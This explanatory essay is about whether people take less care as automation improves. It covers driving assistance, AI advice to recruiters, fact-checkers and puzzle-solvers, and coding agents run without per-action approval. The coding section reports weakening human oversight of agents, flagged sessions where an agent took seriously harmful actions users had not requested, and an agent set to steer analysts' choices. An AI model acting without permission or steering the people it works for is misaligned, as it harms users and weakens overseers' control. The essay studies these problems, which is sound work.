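IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have studied drivers as they get used to partial automation. For the first study, *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2020), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. Cameras recorded when drivers handled a phone, used the car's electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

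At first, drivers did these things about as often with the system on as with it off. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to do them as they had been at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added 19 more Volvo drivers and also counted activities such as eating and grooming. The table shows the share of freeway driving time that drivers spent on phones, controls, food and similar distractions. Group A is the original ten drivers.

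| Group | System off, weeks 1–2 | System off, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were more attentive with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, and less attentive in the last two. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start. Group C's training may have contributed, because the researchers told this group about the system's benefits but had told groups A and B mainly about its limits. But Volvo had also updated the software, and group C used the system far more, so the cause is unclear.

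Some of these figures come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% is roughly nine minutes of distraction.

Drivers also chose when to turn the system on, just as cyclists choose when to wear a helmet. Someone who wants to eat breakfast on the way to work may switch on Pilot Assist first. Weighting the percentages by hours driven gives a rough check on this. Across all its freeway driving, group B was distracted for 12% of the time in the first two weeks and 11% in the last two, so its drivers may have moved some of their distractions to times when the car was steering. In group A the overall share rose from 11% to 17%, but most of the increase came while the system was off.

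If the system does make distraction less dangerous, moving distraction to those times could reduce the overall risk. If it doesn't, the overall risk could rise considerably. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) reports that looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. Group C was distracted for 17% of its driving time with the system off and 32% with Pilot Assist. As a rough guide, if all the distraction in the table doubled the risk, the group's average risk would be about 13% higher with Pilot Assist. The system would have to prevent about 12% of crashes to offset that increase.

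### Little sign of fewer crashes

Partial automation keeps a steady gap and holds the lane, so it might stop dangerous situations from developing and prevent some crashes that emergency braking can't. Cicchino looked for this extra benefit in police reports from 17 states.

On freeways, Nissan Rogues with partial automation ran into the car in front 26% less often per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone. But they also did so 43% less often on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use the system. Something other than the system must explain most of that second difference, and it could explain the first one too. For example, people who pay extra for partial automation may be more careful drivers. Cicchino also found that BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on freeways than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone, but the true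 effect could plausibly be anywhere from 32% fewer to 17% more.

Insurance records show a similar pattern. Cicchino reports that emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8% for the Nissans and 13% for the BMWs. Adding automatic steering to emergency braking and automatic speed control brought no further reduction for either. These were early systems, but newer data also show no added benefit from more steering help. PARTS found in 2025 that lane-keeping assistance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, reduced crashes in which a single vehicle left the road by 5.3%. The reduction was 4.4% for cars that could also centre themselves in the lane. In June 2026, Jessica Jermakian of IIHS said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring that "we don't see a benefit from that type of technology", in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually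 Work*.

Nobody knows how many crashes these systems would prevent if drivers stayed attentive, so we can't calculate an offset fraction or conclude that distraction has cancelled the benefit. Many drivers also seldom use the systems. In one trial that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers had Pilot Assist on for an average of 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version. If BMW drivers used their system for a fifth of their miles and it prevented 30% of lane-departure crashes while it was on, the total number of these crashes would fall by only 6%. Cicchino's study could not have detected a change of that size in either direction.

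Police reports also contain little information about what drivers were doing. In 2026, IIHS used data from safe-driving apps to find that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before 7% to 8% of crashes, while police had recorded phone use in less than 1% of the same crashes. Neither Cicchino nor PARTS knew whether the automation was on when a car crashed.

### Choosing to look away and failing to watch

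A driver may decide that the car is now safe enough for him to answer a message. This is risk compensation in the strict sense, because he accepts more risk in return for something he wants. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey showing that drivers generally believe doing other things is safer with partial automation on. Similarly, the Munich taxi drivers were less attentive because antilock brakes made them feel safer, and people may put less effort into decisions when an AI advises them.

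Another driver may try to watch the road and fail. Supervising a system that seldom needs help is monotonous, and attention drifts. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists this fatigue separately from drivers' excessive trust in the technology. The driver's attention might drift even if he distrusted the system, because the monotony comes from having little to do. He takes less care, but this isn't risk compensation in the strict sense, because he hasn't chosen to take more risk and gains nothing from it.

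The offset fraction doesn't distinguish between these drivers, so a large offset would not show that people had chosen to take more risk. Reduced vigilance also doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a more reliable system. Suppose the driver of an early system has to intervene 100 times in 1,000 miles and misses 5% of those moments. A later version requires only one intervention in 1,000 miles, but its bored driver misses half of them. Missed interventions fall from 5 to 0.5 per 1,000 miles. They would have fallen to 0.05 if the driver had stayed as alert as before, so the offset fraction is about 0.09.

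The field studies mostly recorded the first kind of inattention, deliberate acts such as picking up a phone or a sandwich. Cameras will miss much of the second kind, because a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else counts as attentive.

The two can also be hard to separate. Mueller and colleagues point out that people sometimes do other things at the wheel to stay alert when driving is dull. Stopping bored drivers from using their phones might therefore make them sleepy.

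A driver who chooses to look away may stop if he is penalized, for example by losing the use of the system, or if he learns that the system is less capable than he thought. Penalties do less for a driver who is already trying to pay attention. An alarm might rouse him, but he needs a less passive task. Drivers are more likely to stay engaged when the system lets them share the steering than when it switches off if they turn the wheel even slightly, according to an IIHS study described in Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*.

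### Reminders and lockouts

Most carmakers use alerts to keep drivers attentive. Mueller and colleagues studied how 14 people with no experience of partial automation responded to these alerts during a month with a Tesla Model 3. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts.

At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by detecting force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it flashed a message on the central screen. If the driver ignored the message, a tone usually sounded within about 15 seconds. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

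The drivers quickly learned how this worked. By the fourth week, first-stage alerts had increased by 26% per mile, while alerts that went beyond the first stage had fallen by 64%. Around first-stage alerts, drivers had their hands off the wheel more (by 33 percentage points), looked away from both the road and the screen more (9 points) and spent more time on activities unrelated to driving (9 points). They put their hands back on the wheel no faster than before, but took them off again about a second sooner after the alert stopped.

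The drivers seem to have chosen to be inattentive rather than failed to stay vigilant, because they had learned how long they could ignore the car before it penalized them. The penalties did discourage long lapses through the end of the month. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16.

The reminders were less successful at getting drivers to watch the road. In the ten seconds before a first-stage alert, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time. This fell to 56% during the alert, mainly because they looked at the screen, and rose to 74% afterwards. The alert was a prompt to hold the wheel, and more drivers had a hand on it afterwards.

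The study had no comparison group of drivers who received no alerts, so it can't show how much worse the drivers' attention would have been without them. It also covered only behaviour around the alerts, and a month is too short to show whether the drivers had formed lasting habits.

Cameras that track the driver's eyes or head could make it harder for a driver who isn't watching the road to keep the system on by nudging the wheel. But when IIHS tested 14 systems, it rated the safeguards of 11 poor and only one acceptable (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

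### Cars without a driver

A fully driverless car removes both problems because nobody in it has to watch the road. IIHS found in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The estimate is based on 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. The taxis also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026).

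People could still compensate by travelling more. If driverless taxis replaced human drivers and kept their 68% lower crash rate, total crashes would return to their old level only if people travelled about three times as far.

Other road users may also change their behaviour. A pedestrian who expects a driverless car to stop may step out in front of it, and a driver may cut in more sharply. Waymo's crash rate includes the effects of any such behaviour between 2021 and 2024, but people had little experience of driverless cars then and may take more risks as they get used to them.

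## Recruiters given better and worse AI advice

An office worker who checks an AI's recommendations has much the same job as a driver who supervises an automated car, and may also pay less attention as the system improves. This is easier to study in office work than in driving because the experimenter can set the AI's accuracy, knows the right answers, and can randomly assign people to systems.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website. He asked each to review 44 job applications and decide whether each applicant was good enough at maths to deserve an interview. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' maths, so he knew which applicants were good enough.

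He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI tools, which were about 75%, about 85% and more than 99% accurate. Recruiters knew from the instructions how accurate their tool was. Software engineers had written the two weaker algorithms for an earlier study, while the third tool passed on the right answers. Recruiters reviewed four applications alone and eight with their AI, and learned after each one whether they were right. The main results come from the other 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

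| | No AI | AI about 75% accurate | AI about 85% accurate | AI over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Correctness and confidence combined (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 s | 30 s | 19 s | 19 s |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 85% AI spent nearly 40% less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so it is more accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work longer than that the stronger one made them less attentive. Recruiters in every group opened about eight sections of each application, so those with the weaker AI don't seem to have used the extra ten seconds to find more information.

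The difference in accuracy is much less certain. The group with the weaker AI was correct one percentage point more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about half the time. Compared with the weaker AI, the stronger AI could plausibly have changed accuracy by anything from a 2-point gain to a 4-point loss. The weaker AI group's lead on the combined scale is of borderline statistical significance. That scale rewards confidence as well as correctness, so recruiters who spent longer on an application might score higher just because they felt surer of their correct answers.

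Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker AI almost entirely to experienced recruiters, who gained 3.1 points from it, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4. Both estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups differed.

The rise in agreement from 53% to 74% is also a poor guide to how much less carefully recruiters worked. If recruiters had ignored the weaker, 75% accurate AI and made mistakes unrelated to its mistakes, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, because both would usually have been right. The actual figure was 53%, so either recruiters reacted against its advice or the measure of agreement is stricter than checking whether the two decisions matched.

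### Overriding a better adviser

Collins (2024), in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same results. He reports that recruiters scored 72.3% with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one, which matches the paper's tables. Recruiters with the stronger AI would have scored about 85% if they had always followed its advice, so overriding it lowered their score by about 11 points. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

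The results with the near-perfect AI support his argument. Recruiters who used it had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they overrode it on about one application in seven, which lowered their scores by about 15 points. Reduced care can't explain this loss, because a recruiter who did no work and accepted all the AI's advice would have had the best score.

The experiment left out some reasons for keeping people involved in hiring. Dell'Acqua mentions that applicants write résumés to get past screening software and workers may know things an algorithm doesn't. His recruiters judged only maths ability, from a few facts about each person, so they had little chance to add anything to the algorithm's advice. Collins's conclusion is right for this task but may not hold for hiring in general.

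Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the stronger AI had performed "very well", had made "a few" mistakes and was right in the "vast majority" of cases, while the weaker one had performed "well", had made "some" mistakes and was right in the "large majority". Any of these phrases could have changed how they worked. They would not have learned much about the difference from practice, since in eight applications the weaker AI would make two mistakes on average and the stronger one 1.2. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect and that the difference in accuracy wouldn't replicate, though he is more optimistic that the difference in time would.

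People do respond to mistakes they see for themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagram-drawing tasks, and those who saw more errors used it less. The range of error rates was much wider than the difference between Dell'Acqua's two main tools.

To calculate an offset fraction for the recruiters, we would need to know how they would have scored with the stronger AI if they had worked as hard as the group with the weaker one. If their scores would have risen by the AI's full ten-point advantage, the offset is about 1.1, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.4. But this figure would combine the effects of reduced care and the opposite mistake, overriding good advice.

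Even if the one-point difference is real, using a weaker AI to keep people alert is expensive. The extra 11 seconds cost about 13 cents per application at the recruiters' average wage, or about $13 for each mistake avoided. Letting the stronger AI decide alone would have avoided far more mistakes and cost nothing in wages.

### When better advice can lower accuracy

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. A recruiter sees the AI's assessment of a candidate and can either accept it or make an effort to find out the truth. The effort is worthwhile only if the AI is likely enough to be wrong. As the AI improves, the recruiter checks fewer candidates and misses the AI's mistakes about the rest.

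In the model, a recruiter who makes the effort to check a candidate always learns the truth. Joint accuracy is therefore perfect with a useless AI, because the recruiter checks everyone, and with a flawless AI, because it makes no mistakes. It is lower in between, so a graph of joint accuracy against AI accuracy is U-shaped. Dell'Acqua notes that the curve would look more like a J if effort improved accuracy without making it perfect.

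A simpler version shows when the fall occurs. Suppose a recruiter is right 95% of the time when he is careful, but would give up to ten percentage points of accuracy to avoid the effort. He will check the AI's advice if its accuracy is below 85%, and copy it otherwise.

| AI's accuracy | What the recruiter does | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Checks | 95% |
| 88% | Copies the AI | 88% |
| 97% | Copies the AI | 97% |

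Improving the AI's accuracy from 80% to 88% more than doubles the recruiter's mistakes. His choice is still sensible, because he gives up seven points of accuracy to save effort worth ten points to him. His employer is worse off, because it bears the mistakes but not the effort. This is moral hazard again. It would not be moral hazard if the recruiter bore all the consequences of his mistakes and still preferred to save the effort.

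In the model, joint accuracy falls only while the AI is good enough to copy but worse than a careful person. Dell'Acqua's experiment shows no sign of meeting this condition. Recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, less often than either AI, and those who spent 30 seconds per application with the weaker AI reached only 75%. Unless more effort could have taken them past the stronger AI's 85%, copying it would not have made them less accurate. The model also implies that people who underrate an AI make better decisions, because their extra checking always finds the truth. But in the experiment, people who overrode a nearly perfect AI made worse decisions.

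The model also leaves out what people do with the time they save. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who can spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. In their model, a better AI always raises total output if the worker judges its ability correctly, and can lower it only if the worker overestimates the AI and withdraws too much effort. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that a firm may gain from a better AI even if its staff take less care over each task, provided they judge the AI's ability correctly.

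### Fact-checkers who relied on themselves

A larger experiment found that reduced care did little damage. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each and saw, for each one, an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true. Participants could look things up, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20.

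Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Some of this gap may arise because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people. The second stage avoided this problem by hiding the AI's assessment of some statements at random. Showing the assessment reduced the average time from about 48 seconds to 45, and reduced the share of statements for which participants consulted outside sources from 69% to 63%.

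Their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort made people's own judgement only about 0.1 percentage points less accurate. Even if that loss fully carried over to their final answers, the offset fraction would be about 0.03.

Like the recruiters, these participants overrode good advice. Whenever the AI's confidence was above about two thirds, they scored lower than they would have by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants did this mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's assessment of those uncertain cases raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, a statistically insignificant gain.

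Agarwal and colleagues also projected how accurate people would be with a better AI. GPT-4o classified 73.3% of statements correctly, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol gets 86.4% right with web access. They predict that the accuracy of people who see the AI's assessments would rise from 74.1% to 83.0%, about two thirds of the AI's own improvement.

This projection assumes that people would respond to "90% likely" from the new model exactly as they did from the old one. It therefore includes people's tendency to work less when an AI sounds confident. It leaves out the possibility that they would check a system less once they had learned how good it was, which is the response that matters most for risk compensation.

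### A hidden change in accuracy

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which followed hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

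In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about four times in five. They were also more confident than people without it.

The chatbot was right about half the time, so people who had it still did better on average, at about 51%. If people relied on it the same way whatever its accuracy, it would have to get nearly two thirds of puzzles wrong before it did harm overall. Relying heavily on an AI can be reasonable even if it looks careless on the puzzles the AI gets wrong.

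These experiments don't test risk compensation directly, because participants couldn't tell how accurate the chatbot would be on a given puzzle. Under Hedlund's conditions, people have to notice an improvement before they can respond to it. The experiments do show how many mistakes people miss once they rely on an AI.

### Paying people to check

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

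| Result | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With incentives and feedback, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers twice as often, but they also became much better at solving puzzles by themselves. Compared with having no chatbot, a wrong answer lowered their performance by about 12 points without the incentives and feedback and about 19 points with them. They made fewer mistakes overall, but a faulty chatbot hurt their performance at least as much. Everyone in the treated group got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which one helped.

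Motivating people to check an AI's work may also become more expensive as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a theoretical result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose checking a case takes effort that a worker values at $1, and the employer pays a bonus for each AI mistake the worker catches. If the AI errs in 4% of cases, the bonus must be at least $25 to make checking worthwhile. If it errs in 1%, the bonus must be at least $100. The employer pays the larger bonus less often, so the expected cost per case is the same, but checking prevents only a quarter as many mistakes.

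### Fixed tasks and fixed stakes

The experiments with recruiters, fact-checkers and puzzle-solvers all measured reduced care on a task that someone else had chosen. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had 44 applications to review regardless of which AI they had, and every mistake counted equally. Recruiters who trusted the stronger AI couldn't use it to fill a more senior post or screen ten times as many applicants. The experiments therefore couldn't measure whether people give an AI higher-stakes work, or more work, when they trust it more. Even a finding that reduced care offset none of the gain from better AI (an offset fraction of 0) wouldn't show how much of that gain a company would lose in these other ways.

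How much less careful people become with a better AI may also depend on the stakes. In interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One said they would not directly use an AI's output for a "high-priority or high-value" task. If people do what they say, higher stakes could restore some of the care they had stopped taking. If a company doubled the stakes and its staff responded by letting through half as many mistakes, the expected harm would be unchanged. An experiment to test this would have to let participants decide which tasks to give the AI, and make some mistakes much more serious than others.

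## Programmers letting coding agents act without approval

Coding agents are AI agents that write and change software, which may involve deleting files, installing programs or sending data over the internet. Programmers can choose how much an agent does before anyone looks at the agent's work, whereas the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study had to make every decision themselves.

Most of the evidence on how programmers make this choice comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, one of the most widely used coding agents. Anthropic earns more when people use Claude Code more, so independent data are valuable where they exist.

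Anthropic's *permission modes* describes how Claude Code asks for permission. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A programmer who asks it to fix a bug might approve an edit, then a command to run the tests, then a second edit. Another setting lets it edit files freely but still makes it ask before most other commands. Users can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance, or turn off nearly all the requests so that the agent can work through a whole task without waiting for approval. A programmer who turns them off is taking less care, unless they check the agent's work in some other way.

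### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. In the table, a turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops, and only one turn in a thousand is longer than the figures given for "longest turns".

| Measure | Comparison | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | Users with under 50 sessions and with 750 | About 20% | Over 40% |
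| Turns the user interrupted | Users with about 10 sessions and experienced users | 5% | About 9% |
| Longest turns | Autumn 2025 and early January 2026 | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic staff | August and December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic's researchers suggest this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, so autonomy grew only in unusually long turns.

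Independent data show a similar pattern. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes.

The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect who keeps using the agent. The study's figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked.

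### Reliability or familiarity

Programmers who grant agents more autonomy because the agents have become more reliable are showing risk compensation. Anthropic's staff may have done this, since they intervened 39% less often as Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But they may also have been watching as closely as ever. If success rose from 30% to 60%, for example, failures would have fallen by 43%, and people who stepped in only when something went wrong would have intervened about that much less. The success rate is also based on Claude's own judgments of which tasks succeeded.

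Anthropic points out that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping each time it released a better model. This suggests that the models' abilities weren't the only cause, and that growing trust, more ambitious tasks or improvements to the product may have contributed. But users may still have been responding to greater reliability. They need time to find out what a new model can do, just as drivers do with new brakes, and some learn faster than others, so a sudden improvement could change behaviour gradually.

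Programmers give both reasons. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 32% said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times, and 34% said they had become less careful about its requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust.

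The best evidence that familiarity makes people less careful is an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no damage. Testers refused about 17% of these requests when they came early in a session but only about 5% when they came after 50 or more other requests, even though the agent had not become more reliable.

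Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the results compare different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fifty harmless requests are also some evidence that the next one will be harmless. Still, any tester who read the dangerous request would have seen the command.

Agents' reliability and programmers' familiarity with them probably both matter. If familiarity is the cause, programmers would become less careful even with an agent that never improved. Their lapses would still do harm, but that harm wouldn't count as offsetting the gain from better models, because the improvement wouldn't have caused it.

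### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's researchers think that experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this account, but it doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely, because it could come entirely from their using auto-approval in more of their sessions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people interrupt only in sessions with auto-approval, and that all sessions have about the same number of turns. New users would then interrupt 25% of turns in those sessions (5% ÷ 20%), and experienced users about 23% (9% ÷ 40%).

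Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted the agent to correct it or give it missing technical context in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some people stopped it because they already had what they needed.

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of Claude Code turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. That rate was stable over time, while the share of sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. Part of that rise may reflect a change in the sample, which grew from about 200 projects in April to more than 700 in September.

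Users were much more likely to object after the agent had finished. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, even when the agent wrote nearly all the code. Checking afterwards works well for a bad edit, which the programmer can undo, but not for a leaked password.

Claude Code can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the open-source sessions, however, it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it.

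*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 203 developers to test whether those who gave coding agents more autonomy also used more safeguards, such as limits on what the agent can access. That would be expected if they had replaced approval with other checks. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards was statistically significant. In 48 of 77 other comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often.

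Careful checking of the finished code didn't make much difference either. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of it, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. These figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without much thought can be reasonable. The survey also found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, so some may have relied on that instead. But people who stay involved can still defer to the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent assigned to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time.

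A less worrying possibility is that experienced users give better instructions. An agent with clear instructions can run longer without being more likely to do damage. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that an expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions and a novice's to five. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise were about twice as likely to end in verified success. Expertise in the paper means knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code, but people may gain both together.

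### How much protection approval gave

Auto-approval adds danger only to the extent that manual approval was preventing harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission requests. By August 2026, they were approving 97%. Even careful users could have a high approval rate. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Rejections may have fallen from 7% to 3% because agents made fewer bad requests or because users read requests less carefully.

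Users do reject proposals when they have something substantial to judge. They turned down 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command, so some of the difference in rejection rates would exist even if users read both with equal care.

The testers' results show more directly how much manual approval helped. Overall, they refused only 13.6% of the dangerous requests. If programmers do no better, about 86 of every 100 dangerous requests get through with manual approval and all 100 get through without it, an increase of 16%. If a new model made half as many dangerous requests and everyone responded by giving up manual approval, the offset fraction would be 0.16. But if programmers had been catching half of the dangerous requests, the same response would double the number that got through, and the offset fraction would be 1.

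The testers may have been less careful than programmers are at work, because they had no code of their own to lose. But manual approval didn't always prevent damage in real use. Of the sessions with manual approval that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested. Flagged sessions are unusual, so the rate in ordinary sessions is presumably much lower.

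By then many users had stopped approving everything by hand. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. About 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. As of June, half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and this share was rising by about one percentage point a week. The one-quarter figure isn't directly comparable with the 20% and 40% in the February study, which grouped sessions by the user's experience.

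*Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a research preview of an optional mode in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, unless the user had chosen another. It later became the default for command-line and code-editor sessions on every plan, except in organizations with special settings for American health-privacy law. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

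The company published the testers' results to justify this change, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The software developer Simon Willison was more sceptical of some of its other claims, but he agreed that constantly asking people to click "OK" would not make them behave safely.

A new default can change people's behaviour even if they haven't noticed any improvement in the agent. The share of sessions without manual approval is therefore a much poorer measure of trust after August 2026 than before.

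### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concluded in a February study that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". Its evidence included an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code at the time lasted about 42 minutes.

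Anthropic acknowledges that these figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent might do the same task much faster. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, and a system that fails half the time is unsuitable for important work that nobody checks. The improvement among Anthropic's staff is better evidence, because they got better results while intervening less.

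Baumann and colleagues used an automated tool to count security weaknesses in new code. They found 0.47 per thousand lines when an agent wrote virtually everything, compared with 0.15 when people and agents both contributed. The difference is a reason for caution, but people may use the two approaches for different kinds of software, so the agent's autonomy may not explain all of it.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive have made arguments similar to Anthropic's about the overhang. All three companies would benefit if people handed more work to AI. If they are right that people could grant more autonomy without causing more harm than before the models improved, the extra autonomy granted so far has offset only part of the safety gain.

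### Whether the stakes have risen

Programmers who give an agent more autonomy aren't necessarily trusting it with higher-stakes work. An agent can work alone for an hour on a hobby game, or delete a customer database with a single approved command.

Anthropic assessed the stakes by examining about a million actions on its public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably below 73%.

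If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so most long coding tasks may include none.

People seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This lower involvement is not necessarily unsafe, because a complex task can have low stakes. For example, a failed attempt to write a compiler may do no harm. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks.

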